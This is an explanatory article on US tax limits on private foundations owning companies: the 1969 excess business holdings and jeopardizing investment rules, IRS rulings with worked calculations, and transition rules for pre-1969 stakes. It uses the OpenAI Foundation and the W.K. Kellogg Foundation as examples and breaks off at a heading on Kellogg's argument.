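# US limits on charities that own companies: excess business holdings, jeopardizing investments and the OpenAI Foundation

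## Private foundations, public charities and why Congress limited company ownership

Charities exempt from US income tax under section 501(c)(3) of the Internal Revenue Code are either private foundations or public charities, and this classification largely determines how much of a company they may own. A private foundation, typically a fund endowed by one donor, family or company, may normally keep no more than 20 percent of a company's voting stock, minus the share held by its donors, managers and their relatives. If it exceeds that limit, it owes a federal excise tax. Most public charities face no such limit.

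The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company behind ChatGPT, received about 26 percent of that company in October 2025. A private foundation could not normally keep such a large stake, but the OpenAI Foundation owes no tax on the holding because it is currently a public charity. The difference in treatment comes from how the tax code classifies charities and what Congress was trying to stop when it limited such holdings in 1969.

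### How the code sorts charities

Section 509(a) of the code contains no positive description of a private foundation. Every 501(c)(3) organization is one unless it fits an exception, and in the reading of the IRS, the federal tax agency, the effect is to split the whole field in two. The main exceptions, which make up the public charities, are these:

- Churches and associations of churches qualify because of what they are.
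- Schools, colleges and universities qualify if they have a regular faculty, a curriculum and a student body.
- Hospitals qualify, as do medical research organizations affiliated with them.
- Publicly supported charities qualify through their funding. Broadly, about a third of their support has to come from the public, government bodies and other outside sources, as gifts or as payment for things like admissions and services.
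- Supporting organizations qualify through the charities they serve. They exist to benefit one or more other public charities, and they operate under those charities' control or in connection with them.

A few narrower categories also qualify, including organizations that test products for public safety and, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *501(c)(3) Organization*, endowment funds for state and municipal colleges. A school or hospital keeps its status however large its endowment grows, but a charity whose status depends on public support must keep passing a calculation called the public support test.

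Congress separated private foundations from public charities in the same 1969 law that created the ownership limit. The Joint Committee on Internal Revenue Taxation's *Summary of H.R. 13270, the Tax Reform Act of 1969* (1969), which congressional staff prepared while the bill was before the Senate, explains the distinction on the grounds that charities with broad support have to justify their existence to the public and usually spend at least as much as their income. It also records the objection that any arithmetic test can treat two nearly identical organizations very differently because one just passes and the other just misses. Both points matter for a charity whose classification depends on its funding.

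Public charities are generally exempt from the ownership limit, but in 2006 Congress extended it to certain supporting organizations and to donor-advised funds. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity whose donors can advise the charity on how to spend the money.

### The inquiries before 1969

Foundations had attracted suspicion for half a century by then. *Private Foundation's Topsy Turvy Road* (Byrnes, 2004) divides the official inquiries into two groups that reached conflicting conclusions. A federal commission in 1916, the House's Reece Committee in 1954 and the Patman reports of the 1960s alleged widespread abuse, including tax avoidance and control of the economy. The Cox Committee of 1952, the Treasury in 1965 and the Petersen Commission of 1970 found little abuse and recommended modest regulation.

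In 1950, the House approved a bill to deny the tax deduction to donors who gave company stock to a foundation while controlling both the foundation and the company. The House tax committee reasoned that a donor who kept such control had not completed a gift, according to Caplin & Drysdale's *The 1969 Private Foundation Law*. This proposal did not become law, but Congress did start taxing the income that foundations earned directly from unrelated businesses. It also ended the tax exemption for companies that qualified only because they passed their profits to a charity.

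Representative Wright Patman, a Texas Democrat who chaired a House small-business subcommittee, reopened the subject in the early 1960s. His inquiry covered 534 foundations from 1951 to 1960 and produced seventeen recommendations. A law review comment, *The Patman Report*, groups the recommendations under foundation control of businesses, foundation influence over business, and government supervision. Patman also wanted an immediate moratorium on new tax exemptions for foundations, according to an account reproduced in Philanthropy Daily. The Treasury then reviewed Patman's material and its own records.

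### The 1965 Treasury report

The Treasury Department (1965), in its *Report on Private Foundations*, told the congressional tax committees that most foundations operated without tax abuse but that a minority had serious faults. It proposed specific rules rather than the time limit on foundations' lives that some critics wanted.

In the Treasury's survey of about 1,300 selected foundations, about 180 held at least 10 percent of some class of a company's stock. Of these, 109 held 20 percent or more, and 40 owned a company outright. One foundation controlled 26 corporations, including a metropolitan newspaper, several banks and three large hotels, most of them in a single city. Another controlled 45 corporations. The survey figures do not measure harm. For evidence of harm, the Treasury relied on individual cases, identifying the foundations by letters instead of names.

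Of the roughly 180 foundations with large stakes, 121 owned stock in a company alongside a donor or the donor's relatives. A family could use a foundation to reduce its taxes and keep control of its company in two ways. An owner could give voting shares to a foundation that the family ran, take an income tax deduction, remove the shares from the taxable estate, and later hand the foundation's board to the children, giving them control of the company. Alternatively, the owner could divide the company's stock into voting and nonvoting shares. The foundation received the nonvoting shares, which carried most of the value, and the children received the voting shares with little or no gift or estate tax. *Business Week* openly described the motive in a 1960 issue, in advice that the Treasury reprinted: "The real motive behind most private foundations is keeping control of wealth."

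Charity often received very little from these gifts. Members of one family claimed deductions of almost $2 million for giving a foundation shares in their company. The company paid no dividends in 1962 or 1963, and the small dividends of the previous four years seem to have brought the foundation less than $5,000 a year. One reason is that an owner in a high tax bracket did better by leaving profits in the company and selling shares later at the lower capital gains rate, while the foundation needed cash right away. The foundation could seldom sell its shares, since few outsiders want a minority stake in a family firm.

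The Treasury also thought that foundation-owned companies competed unfairly. A taxable corporation that set aside $1 million of earnings to start a subsidiary had about $500,000 left after tax. If it instead gave the $1 million to a foundation to run the business, it could deduct the gift, so the whole sum was available. Foundations also pressed less for dividends than other owners, so their companies could reinvest more of their profits. The Treasury described a foundation-owned evening newspaper that took seven wire services, when papers of its size took one to three, and that had forced its rival to lower its subscription price.

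The remaining complaint was that businesses distracted directors from charity. Overseeing 26 businesses would leave directors less time for charitable work, and some became attached to businesses that were failing. One foundation kept a printing company going even though it lost money every year from 1959 to 1963, including $150,000 in 1962. This argument would apply even to a board entirely independent of the donor.

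The Treasury acknowledged that in some cases a foundation's business was profitable, the money reached charity promptly and no insider benefited, but it judged these benefits minor and occasional. Most foundations owned no business and seemed no worse off, which suggested to the Treasury that foundations had no real need to own one.

The Treasury proposed capping a foundation's stake just below 20 percent of a company's votes or of its total value. It chose that figure because a block of that size very often carries effective control and its owner will almost inevitably become involved in the company's affairs. Businesses that themselves served the foundation's charitable purpose would be exempt.

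### What Congress enacted, and the case against it

Congress kept the 20 percent figure but changed what it covered. The Treasury had wanted to count only the foundation's own shares, and to deal with family firms separately by postponing the donor's deduction until the foundation sold the stock or the family lost control. The House bill addressed both problems with one limit on the combined shares of the foundation and its insiders, so a foundation with 5 percent of a company can exceed the limit if its founder's family holds another 20 percent. The congressional staff noted that supporters preferred a duty to sell to a lost deduction because donors could still give valuable stock and the foundation would have time to turn it into something useful.

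The House passed the bill on August 7, 1969, by 394 votes to 30, and the Senate passed its version on December 11 by 69 to 22, according to the Joint Committee on Internal Revenue Taxation's *General Explanation of the Tax Reform Act of 1969* (1970). President Nixon signed the Tax Reform Act on December 30. The Senate's tax committee had been more lenient than the House about stakes that foundations already owned, and the final law partly protected those stakes. The committee had also made a much harsher proposal, to end every grantmaking foundation's tax exemption after 40 years, but the final law did not include it. The ownership limit mainly affected the largest foundations, those with more than $10 million in assets, according to HistPhil (2020), a blog on the history of philanthropy.

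The IRS now says Congress limited foundations' business holdings to stop individuals from keeping control of a business by moving it into a foundation. The Senate Finance Committee's *Summary of H.R. 13270, Tax Reform Act of 1969* (1969) describes a broader purpose. The committee was concerned that the incentive to control a business draws effort away from charity "whether or not the foundation management is independent of donor control." On that reading, the law's purpose covers even a board with no ties to any donor. The difference matters for a charity like OpenAI's, which has no founding family passing a firm to its heirs.

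The congressional staff set out opponents' arguments alongside those in favor. Opponents argued that donors whose wealth consisted of one company would hesitate to give if they would eventually lose control of it, so fewer foundations would form and existing ones would grow more slowly. They also argued that a community might depend on a local company and have good reason to want it protected from a change of control. In their view, foundation managers should decide when to sell an investment, without being bound by the tax code. They also held that a donor who had irrevocably given the stock away had done what the law required, and that nobody had grounds for complaint as long as the stock earned a fair return for charity.

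Perhaps the most serious objection was that the limit was unnecessary because the rest of the bill would ban deals between foundations and their insiders and require a minimum payout to charity each year. The Treasury had anticipated this in 1965. It argued that no ban on insider dealing could realistically police favors and jobs for relatives across a manufacturing business with 800 employees. A payout rule would set only a minimum, and a foundation could meet it from other assets while the family company continued to pay nothing.

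The first of these replies is stronger than the second. The IRS warns its auditors that a foundation with no substantial assets besides the company's stock may have no cash for its payout unless the company pays dividends or someone gives or lends it money. The payout rule therefore does put pressure on the company to pay dividends or on such a foundation to sell stock, but it doesn't address who controls the company in the meantime.

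### Limits on control and limits on risk

The ownership limit is one of six rules for private foundations that the 1969 Act placed in consecutive sections of the code.

| Section | What it does |
|---|---|
| 4940 | Taxes a foundation's net investment income, at 4 percent in the original Act and at a lower rate today. |
| 4941 | Penalizes self-dealing, meaning sales, loans, leases and similar transactions between a foundation and its insiders. |
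| 4942 | Requires a yearly payout for charitable purposes, now 5 percent of the value of net investment assets. |
| 4943 | Taxes excess business holdings, the part of a stake in a company that is above the permitted level. |
| 4944 | Taxes jeopardizing investments, those so imprudent that they endanger the foundation's charitable purposes. |
| 4945 | Taxes spending on lobbying, electioneering and certain grants made without the required safeguards. |

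Sections 4943 and 4944 can both affect a foundation that holds a great deal of one stock, but they address different dangers. Section 4943 is about control. Its basic measure, set out in the U.S. Code's *Title 26—Internal Revenue Code*, is the foundation's percentage of the company's voting stock. The tax does not depend on how much of the foundation's wealth is in the company or how good the investment is, so a stake that is too large is taxable even if the company is very well run.

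Section 4944 covers investments that put a charity's money at risk. Before 1969, a foundation manager could put the endowment into commodity futures or options, or buy shares with borrowed money, and face no specific penalty, because the existing rule against such investments covered only accumulated income. The new rule covered all of a foundation's assets. The Senate Finance Committee wanted the IRS to judge an investment as a prudent trustee would have when the foundation made it, without using hindsight if it lost money. Critics argued that the abuse was too rare to justify a federal rule, and that the old rule had caused few problems mainly because the IRS had rarely enforced it.

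Two hypothetical foundations show how the limits on excess business holdings (section 4943) and jeopardizing investments (section 4944) differ. The first has $1 billion, all in shares of one very large public company, which give it 1 percent of the votes. If its insiders own none of the stock, it complies with section 4943, however badly a fall in the share price would hurt it. Any challenge to the investment would have to come under section 4944. The second also has $1 billion, spread across thousands of securities, plus 30 percent of the voting stock of a sound local business worth $1 million. Its endowment is in no danger, but it would normally have to sell a third of its stake in the business to comply with section 4943, which would barely change its overall investment risk.

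## How the excess business holdings tax is calculated: an IRS ruling worked through

Shares owned by insiders, whom the tax code calls disqualified persons, count against a private foundation's 20 percent allowance. *Rev. Rul. 81-111* (1981), a legal interpretation published by the IRS with simplified facts, concerns a foundation that owned 15 of a company's 100 voting shares, each carrying one vote. Disqualified persons owned another 20, and many unconnected individuals owned the remaining 65.

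The foundation's permitted holdings, the most it could keep under the normal rule, were 20 minus 20, or zero, so all 15 of its shares were excess business holdings.

The foundation could have kept all 15 of its shares only under a higher limit of 35 percent, which would have allowed it 35 minus the 20 held by its disqualified persons. To use that limit, a foundation and its disqualified persons must together own no more than 35 percent of the voting stock. The foundation must also satisfy the IRS that someone outside this group has effective control of the company, meaning the power to direct its management and policies. The combined stake was exactly 35 percent, which met the first condition, but no outsider had effective control. None of the other shareholders owned enough stock to direct the company or had historically elected most of its board, and they had no voting agreement with one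 another.

The IRS compared this with a company where the foundation and its disqualified persons had the same stakes, but one outsider owned the other 65 shares and had elected a majority of the directors. Because that outsider had effective control, the 35 percent limit applied and the foundation could keep its shares.

According to the IRS, the first foundation had to prove that somebody else controlled the company. Proof that the foundation and its disqualified persons could not control it, and never had, would not have been enough. This makes some sense, because a 35 percent block is most powerful when the other shareholders are scattered, but it is harsh on a foundation that has no influence. *IRC 4943*, an IRS staff training text that reprints the ruling, acknowledges that the IRS reads the requirement "very strictly" and that the higher limit will apply in "relatively few situations."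 In practice, the limit for a company with widely scattered shareholders is 20 percent.

An outsider can control the company without owning a majority of its shares. A minority group of shareholders qualifies if it has historically elected most of the directors. Control can also come from a contract or a voting trust, in which shareholders give their votes to a trustee.

### Whose shares count

Disqualified persons are a wider group than the founding family. The IRS's *IRC Section 4946*, a guide with advice for auditors, includes the following:

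- **Substantial contributors** have given the foundation more than $5,000 in total, and that total is also more than 2 percent of everything the foundation had received by the end of the year of the gift. The creator of a charitable trust counts regardless of the amount.
- **Foundation managers** are its officers, directors and trustees, and anyone else who regularly exercises general authority over its policy or administration. Outside lawyers, accountants and investment advisers do not count if they act only in those roles.
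- **Owners of major donors** hold more than 20 percent of a company, partnership or trust that is itself a substantial contributor.
- **Family members** of anyone in these groups are their spouses, ancestors and descendants, and the descendants' spouses. Brothers and sisters are not on the list.
- **Entities they own** are companies, partnerships, trusts and estates in which these people together hold more than 35 percent.
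- **Related private foundations** have the same people in control, or received at least 85 percent of their money from the same people.

Under the 2 percent test, how much a donor must give to count as a substantial contributor depends on the foundation's total contributions. If a new foundation has received $100,000, 2 percent is $2,000, so anyone who has given more than $5,000 qualifies. If a foundation has received $50 million, a donor must have given more than $1 million. In *Graham v. Commissioner* (2002), the Tax Court found that a taxpayer was not a substantial contributor because his net transfer was below 2 percent of the foundation's total contributions.

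Once donors cross the threshold, they normally remain substantial contributors even if later gifts from others are much larger. They lose the status only if neither they nor their family has given money or served as managers for ten years, and the IRS finds their gifts insignificant compared with another donor's. Family members remain disqualified persons after the donor dies. In *Rockefeller v. United States* (1982), a federal court in Arkansas held that a man was a disqualified person because he descended from a substantial contributor who had died.

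Counting related foundations' shares stops a donor from avoiding the limit by splitting a large stake between two foundations. The regulation on disqualified persons, reproduced in MSSU's *Reg. 53.4946-1 Definitions and Special Rules*, gives the example of a foundation with six directors, four of whom make up the entire board of another foundation. Each foundation must count the other's shares. Public charities are never disqualified persons, so a university's shares in a company do not reduce a foundation's allowance, even if the university was one of the foundation's largest donors.

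### Shares owned through other entities

Disqualified persons may own stock indirectly, through a company, partnership, estate or trust. The IRS generally treats the entity's owners or beneficiaries as owning the stock it holds, in proportion to their interests. Tax lawyers call this constructive ownership. In an example from the IRS's *Excess business holdings of private foundation defined*, a foundation manager owns 50 percent of a company that has no active business but owns 80 percent of a subsidiary. The manager is therefore treated as owning 40 percent of the subsidiary, which leaves the foundation with no normal allowance for holdings in the subsidiary.

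The calculation changes if the company in the middle runs an active business, because its shareholders then do not count as owning its investments. If the company is itself a disqualified person, however, all its investments count against the foundation. In examples from the regulation, CustomsMobile's *§ 53.4943-8*, a disqualified person owns 40 percent of company X, which makes X a disqualified person too because the stake is above 35 percent. X then buys 40 percent of company Y. If X is a passive holding company, only 40 percent of its stake counts, or 16 percent of Y. If X runs an active business, the full 40 percent counts and the foundation has no allowance for Y stock of any kind.

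For trusts, however, the person who will receive the property when the trust ends generally counts as owning all its stock, and people who only receive income from it for life count as owning none. In the regulation's example, the final recipient's interest makes up 60 percent of the trust's value, but that person counts as owning 100 percent of the company whose stock the trust holds. Special rules apply to trusts that divide their benefits between charities and individuals, pension trusts, and trusts their creator can revoke.

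### How the IRS measures voting stock

The IRS regulation on permitted holdings, *§ 53.4943–3*, starts with a company that has 100 shares with one vote each. A foundation owns 30 shares, and its two disqualified persons together own 10. The foundation's permitted holdings are 20 percent of the voting stock minus the 10 percent that the disqualified persons own, which leaves 10 percent, so 20 of its 30 shares are excess.

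Many companies have several classes of shares with different voting rights. In that case, the foundation's percentage normally depends on its power to elect directors, whatever its shares are worth. The calculation has two steps:

1. Work out what proportion of the board each class of stock elects.
2. Multiply that proportion by the foundation's share of the class.

In the regulation's example, one class of stock elects three directors and another elects five. The foundation owns 20 percent of the three-director class and none of the other. That class elects 37.5 percent of the directors, so the foundation owns 20 percent of 37.5 percent, or 7.5 percent, of the voting stock. A foundation that owned the entire three-director class would have 37.5 percent, even if those shares made up only 1 percent of the company's value. This method matters for the OpenAI Foundation, which holds a special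 class of OpenAI stock with the sole power to appoint directors.

The same approach works when classes vote together but with unequal votes. If a class carries 60 percent of all the votes and a foundation owns half of that class, the foundation has 30 percent of the votes.

Other kinds of shareholder power normally do not affect the result. Suppose a company can amend its charter only with the approval of 80 percent of its voting stock. A holder of 21 percent could block any amendment, but the IRS would still count the stake as 21 percent. Shares that the company has bought back or not yet issued do not count.

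The IRS also ignores votes that a holder does not yet have. Some preferred stock gains voting rights only if the company stops paying dividends on it, and the IRS treats that stock as nonvoting until then. Nonvoting shares that the owner can convert into voting shares remain nonvoting until the owner converts them. Options and warrants, which are rights to buy stock, do not count as stock for this purpose.

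A foundation can therefore have a large financial interest in a company, and even a right to buy more votes, without exceeding the limit. Ezel's *Private Letter Ruling 201737003* summarizes a 2017 IRS response to a foundation with such a plan. The foundation would own nonvoting shares in a holding company, voting shares with no more than 20 percent of the power to elect directors, and an option to buy the other voting shares. An unrelated foreign trust held the remaining votes, and no disqualified person had an interest. The IRS ruled that neither the nonvoting shares nor the unexercised option increased the foundation's voting percentage, so the investment alone would not create excess business holdings.

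### Nonvoting stock and the 2 percent exception

A foundation may keep any amount of a company's nonvoting stock as long as its disqualified persons together own no more than 20 percent of the voting stock, or 35 percent if an outsider has effective control. The foundation's own votes don't count toward this limit. In the regulation's example, the foundation and its disqualified persons each have 10 percent of the votes and the foundation also owns 20 nonvoting shares, so it may keep all its voting and nonvoting shares.

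If no disqualified person owns shares, a foundation could in principle hold 20 percent of the votes and most of the company's value. The Treasury's 1965 proposal would not have allowed this.

If disqualified persons own more than the threshold, all the foundation's nonvoting stock is excess, according to the IRS instructions for the tax form. This defeats the share-splitting arrangement the Treasury had criticized, because a family that kept the voting shares would now generally force its foundation to give up the nonvoting ones.

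Whatever disqualified persons own, a foundation has no excess holdings in a company if it and its related foundations own no more than 2 percent of the voting stock and no more than 2 percent of the value of all the company's shares. The exemption disappears entirely above either limit. Suppose disqualified persons own 40 percent of a company with only one class of stock. A foundation with 2 percent owes no tax, but one with 3 percent has an excess of the full 3 percent, not just the 1 percent above the limit.

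### What counts as a business

The limits apply only to holdings in a "business enterprise." The IRS defines this broadly as the active conduct of a trade or business, including any regular sale of goods or services for income unrelated to the charity's purpose. A business counts even if it loses money. Ordinary bonds and loans do not count, because they don't give the charity ownership of the business.

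Three kinds of holdings fall outside the definition.

A **functionally related business** serves the charity's purpose through its activities, not just by supplying money. The IRS training text gives the example of a foundation that publishes an educational magazine with commercial advertising. The foundation may owe income tax on the advertising profits, but the advertising is not a business holding. The category also includes some businesses that are not themselves educational or charitable, such as those that rely on volunteer labor or sell donated goods.

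**Program-related investments** are those a foundation makes mainly to achieve a charitable purpose, and producing income or gain cannot be a significant purpose. The regulation that defines a business enterprise, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 53.4943-10*, gives as examples investments in small businesses in central cities and in companies that help renovate neighborhoods. An investment made chiefly for its returns would not qualify, even if the company did useful work.

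A company is outside the definition if at least 95 percent of its gross income comes from passive sources, such as dividends, interest, rent, royalties and gains from selling property. If the company falls short in one year, the foundation can instead use the company's average passive income over the previous ten years. If a company buys a product under contract and resells it at a uniform markup, without handling it or negotiating the sales, the markup is also passive income.

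A foundation cannot use the exclusion for passive companies to avoid the limits on an active company held through a passive one. If a holding company's only asset is a manufacturer, the foundation may own any amount of the holding company, but the IRS treats the foundation as owning its proportionate share of the manufacturer. In one of the regulation's examples, a foundation and a disqualified person each have 40 percent of the votes in a holding company, which has 50 percent of the votes in an operating company. Each is therefore treated as owning 20 percent of the operating company's voting stock. Under the normal rule, the disqualified person's 20 percent reduces the foundation's permitted holdings to zero.

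The same principles apply to businesses that are not corporations. In a partnership, the share of profits takes the place of voting stock and the share of capital takes the place of nonvoting stock. Suppose a foundation receives 20 percent of a partnership's profits and two disqualified persons receive 4 percent each. The foundation's permitted holdings are 20 percent minus the disqualified persons' combined 8 percent, or 12 percent, so its excess is 8 percent. It could also keep a 30 percent interest in the partnership's capital, because the disqualified persons' share of profits is below 20 percent. A foundation normally may not own an unrelated business as a sole proprietor.

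### Tax rates and deadlines

The U.S. Code's *Title 26* now sets the initial tax at 10 percent of the value of the excess holdings for each tax year in which the foundation has them. The 1981 ruling and the regulations give the rate as 5 percent, but Congress doubled it for tax years beginning after August 17, 2006.

The IRS calculates the tax on the day in the year when the excess was largest. If the excess stayed at its peak for several days, the foundation must use the highest value in that period. The main regulation on the tax, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 53.4943-1*, gives the example of a foundation that starts the year with 100 excess shares worth $100 each. On February 28 it sells 70 of them at $120, the highest price so far. The shares end the year at $80. The taxable value is still $12,000 (100 shares at $120), so at the current 10% rate the foundation would owe $1,200.

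A foundation's excess can also grow while it is selling. In another example, a foundation owns 20 shares, of which five are excess. It sells those five, but disqualified persons buy more shares on the same day, which makes all 15 of its remaining shares excess. The tax is based on those 15 shares, even though the foundation owned more stock earlier in the year.

If the foundation still has excess holdings at the end of the taxable period, it owes an additional tax of 200 percent of their value. The taxable period begins on the first day the foundation has excess holdings and ends when the IRS formally assesses the initial tax or mails a notice of deficiency (a letter stating that the foundation owes the tax), whichever comes first.

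The additional tax is twice the value of the stock and works mainly as a deterrent. The IRS cancels it if the foundation eliminates the excess during a correction period, which generally lasts until 90 days after the agency mails a notice of deficiency for the additional tax, though a Tax Court case can extend it. The initial tax is harder to avoid because the foundation must dispose of the excess within the correction period and also show that it had reasonable cause and did not willfully neglect the rules, according to the IRS's *Taxes on excess business holdings*.

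If the excess arose from something other than the foundation's own purchase, such as a disqualified person buying shares, the foundation can avoid both taxes by disposing of the excess within 90 days of when it knew, or had reason to know, what had happened. The same period applies if the foundation bought shares itself without knowing, or having reason to know, that an earlier purchase by a disqualified person had used up its allowance. If securities laws prevent a sale, the foundation gets extra time.

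The foundation must reduce its own stake during the 90 days, and any buyer must be someone other than a disqualified person. Sales by disqualified persons do not help it meet this deadline, although they can help correct an excess later. If the foundation attaches conditions that prevent the new owner from freely using or selling the shares, the IRS generally treats the foundation as still owning them.

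The 90-day rule depends partly on what a foundation could have found out. In the regulation's example of reasonable precautions, a foundation sends its managers, major donors and related foundations a questionnaire each year about their shareholdings and those of their relatives and companies. If someone does not reply, it sends a second questionnaire but need not send a third.

Congress set long transition periods for stakes that foundations already owned in 1969. A foundation that receives company stock as a gift or bequest normally has five years to dispose of the excess. A separate exception lets some foundations keep a company they own outright.

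### A worked example

Brightwater Pumps is a fictional manufacturer with ten directors. Holders of its 60,000 Class A shares elect six directors, and holders of its 20,000 Class B shares elect the other four. A private foundation created by the company's late founder owns 18,000 Class A shares and 20,000 nonvoting shares.

The founder's daughter, a disqualified person, owns 1,000 Class B shares, which carry 2 percent of the voting power. The foundation has 18 percent, so it is at its limit. On March 1, she buys another 2,000 Class B shares and a passive holding company buys 4,000. She owns half of the holding company, and an unrelated investor owns the rest.

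| Item | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation's voting stock | 30% of Class A × 60% of the board | 18% |
| Daughter's direct stake | 15% of Class B × 40% of the board | 6% |
| Daughter's stake through the holding company | Half of (20% of Class B × 40% of the board) | 4% |
| Foundation's permitted holdings | 20% − 10% | 10% |
| Excess business holdings | 18% − 10% | 8% |

The foundation and the daughter together have 28 percent of the votes, which is below the 35 percent limit. But the foundation cannot use that limit because the other shareholders are scattered and have no voting agreement, so it cannot show that an outsider has effective control. The 20 percent limit applies instead, leaving an excess of 8 percent, or 8,000 Class A shares at 1,000 shares per 1 percent of the votes. The foundation may keep its nonvoting shares because the daughter's total of 10 percent is below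 20 percent.

If the foundation learns of the purchases on March 1, it has until May 30 to sell 8,000 Class A shares to outsiders and avoid the tax. Suppose instead that it does nothing until October, when it sells 5,000. The share price reaches $500 in August and is $400 at the end of the year. The initial tax is 10 percent of the value of all 8,000 shares at $500, or $400,000 on $4 million. If the foundation keeps the remaining 3,000 excess shares into the next year, a further 10 percent tax applies. If it still holds them when the taxable period ends and they are worth $400 each, the additional tax is 200 percent of $1.2 million, or $2.4 million, unless it disposes of them during the correction period.

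The tax would have been far larger if the daughter had bought another 5,500 Class B shares on March 1. Her total would have reached 21 percent of the voting power, reducing the foundation's permitted holdings to zero and making its nonvoting shares excess as well. The excess would have been 38,000 shares instead of 8,000, even though the foundation itself had bought none. If each share were worth $500 at the peak, the initial tax would have been $1.9 million.

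## The W.K. Kellogg Foundation: holdings protected from the 1969 limit

When Congress set the 20 percent limit in 1969, many foundations already owned far more than that. Congress gave special treatment to shares that foundations held on 26 May 1969 and did not tax those stakes immediately. Tax lawyers call these shares present holdings or grandfathered holdings.

The W.K. Kellogg Foundation of Battle Creek, Michigan, was one of the large foundations with a fortune in a single company. Its founder, the cereal maker Will Keith Kellogg, endowed it with shares in his business, and it kept an interest in the company until 2025. A trust created in the 1930s held the shares for the foundation's benefit. Both the ownership limit and the protection for 1969 stakes cover shares held this way.

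Russell Mawby, the foundation's president, described the stake at a 1974 hearing (Senate Finance Committee, *Impact of Current Economic Crisis on Foundations and Recipients of Foundation Money*, 1974). He said the founder's gifts, originally worth $45 million, had a market value of $590 million in 1973. He did not give the trust's percentage of the company, so his figures don't show which of the law's timetables applied. The general rules for 1969 stakes covered the foundation if it and its disqualified persons together held more than 20 percent of the votes.

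### How long foundations had to sell

The House and Senate disagreed about company stakes that foundations already held. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Tax Reform Act of 1969* (1969), the House wanted foundations to meet the ordinary limit within ten years and to sell part of their excess after two years and again after five. The Senate would have let a foundation and its insiders keep up to 50 percent of a company indefinitely. Those with more would have had ten years to come down to 50 percent, or 15 years if they started above 75 percent.

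The final law used the Senate's 50 percent ceiling as an intermediate step and added lower limits. It has three phases, set out in the U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code § 4943*:

| Phase | Length | What the foundation may keep |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 years from 26 May 1969. This becomes 15 years if the foundation and its insiders held more than 75 percent of the votes or value, and 20 years if they held more than 95 percent of the votes. | Everything it held on 26 May 1969 |
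| Second | The next 15 years | With its insiders, no more than their combined 1969 percentage, up to a maximum of 50 percent. If insiders own more than 2 percent of the votes, the foundation's own stake cannot exceed 25 percent. |
| Third | Permanent | With its insiders, no more than 35 percent if the 25 percent limit never applied in the second phase. The 25 percent limit still takes effect if insiders later go above 2 percent. |

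If the 25 percent limit applied during the second phase, it continues into the third, and the combined ceiling stays at the 1969 percentage, up to 50 percent.

In the first phase, the IRS treats the foundation's 1969 shares as if a disqualified person owned them, so the foundation has no holdings of its own to tax. This normally stops the foundation from buying more, because the shares attributed to the disqualified person use up the whole allowance. *Present holdings*, the IRS regulation on these stakes, gives the example of a foundation that owned 50 percent of a company's voting stock and bought another 10 percent in December 1969. The foundation could keep the original 50 percent until May 1979, but the new shares were taxable.

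When the first phase ends, the shares count as the foundation's again. The foundation then uses the ordinary formula, but subtracts the insiders' shares from the combined percentage of 1969, capped at 50 percent, rather than from 20 percent. The regulation calls this starting percentage the substituted level.

The foundation has to do this calculation twice, once for its share of the votes and once for its share of the company's total value, so nonvoting stock can push a protected stake over its ceiling. But a foundation that already meets the ordinary limit can use the ordinary rule for nonvoting stock.

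Major donors or their relatives who owned more than 15 percent of the votes could choose, before 1971, to shorten the foundation's timetable from 15 years to ten. The timetable also paused while a foundation was asking a court to release it from a founding document that prevented it from selling.

### A 60 percent stake through the three phases

Suppose a foundation and its insiders together owned 60 percent of a company on 26 May 1969. The company had one class of shares, so their percentage of the votes equaled their percentage of the value, and no outsider controlled it. Because they owned less than 75 percent, the first phase lasted ten years. After that, the foundation's limit depended heavily on how much of the 60 percent the insiders owned.

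| Date | Foundation's maximum if insiders own 1% | Foundation's maximum if insiders own 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May 1969 | 59% | 55% |
| 26 May 1979 | 49% (50 − 1) | 25% |
| 26 May 1994 | 34% (35 − 1) | 25% |

If insiders owned 1 percent of the company, the foundation had to sell 10 percent of the company by 1979 and another 15 percent by 1994. If insiders owned 5 percent, it had to sell 30 percent in the first ten years. The law was much stricter when the family was still a significant shareholder, which fits Congress's concern about families using foundations to keep control.

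The difference can still matter long after 1994. If the insiders with 1 percent bought enough shares to reach 3 percent, the foundation's limit would fall from 34 to 25 percent. Since 1984, a foundation in this position has had five years to sell the excess, rather than the 90 days it normally gets after an insider's purchase.

Under the final limits, a foundation can no longer own a majority of a company, but 34 percent may still be enough to dominate one whose other shareholders each hold small stakes.

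### Why a foundation cannot rebuild its stake

A protected percentage can fall but generally cannot rise again, a rule tax lawyers call the downward ratchet. If a foundation and its insiders start with 50 percent of a company and sell 2 percent to an outsider, their ceiling becomes 48 percent. The ceiling falls whatever the reason for the sale, whether the law required it or the foundation needed money for grants.

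Suppose the foundation in the first column sells 10 percent of the company in 2000, taking its stake from 34 to 24 percent. With the insiders' 1 percent, the new combined ceiling is 25 percent, so the foundation cannot buy back what it sold. Further sales can lower the ceiling only to 20 percent, where the ordinary limit applies. If the foundation later sold everything and the insiders kept their 1 percent, it could buy back up to 19 percent.

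When insiders sell shares to their foundation, the ceiling on their combined holdings can fall. In an Internal Revenue Service example, insiders own 40 percent of a company and the foundation owns 10 percent. If the insiders sell 2 percent to the foundation, the two still own 50 percent together, but their ceiling drops to 48 percent because the foundation's protected share cannot grow. A permitted sale from the foundation to insiders does not lower the combined ceiling. Congress allowed foundations to sell excess 1969 holdings to insiders at a fair price, even though it was banning most other deals between them. A foundation could therefore comply by selling shares back to the family that had donated them, as long as the combined stake met the limit.

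A company can also reduce a foundation's percentage by issuing new shares to others. Congress relaxed the ratchet for such cases in 1984, so the foundation now keeps its old ceiling if the net reduction is no more than 2 percent and the number of shares it owns stays the same.

### An exception for a narrow group of foundations

The 1969 rules include an exception with conditions so specific that very few foundations could have met them, although section 4943 does not name Kellogg or any other foundation. The exception applies to a foundation incorporated before 1951 that had almost all its assets in one company on 26 May 1969. The foundation had to own more than 90 percent of the company's stock and to have received all of it through gifts or bequests.

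The company also had to be licensed in at least ten states by agencies that regulated its sales or contracts and licensed its professional representatives. The foundation had to have spent substantially all its income on its charitable work over five years, and it could not buy more of the company's stock.

A foundation that qualified could use a ceiling of 51 percent instead of 50, and the later reductions to 35 and 25 percent did not apply. The extra percentage point let the foundation keep a majority of the votes permanently. This exception does not cover a cereal company, so the Kellogg Foundation had to rely on the general rules.

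### Kellogg's argument for keeping its stock

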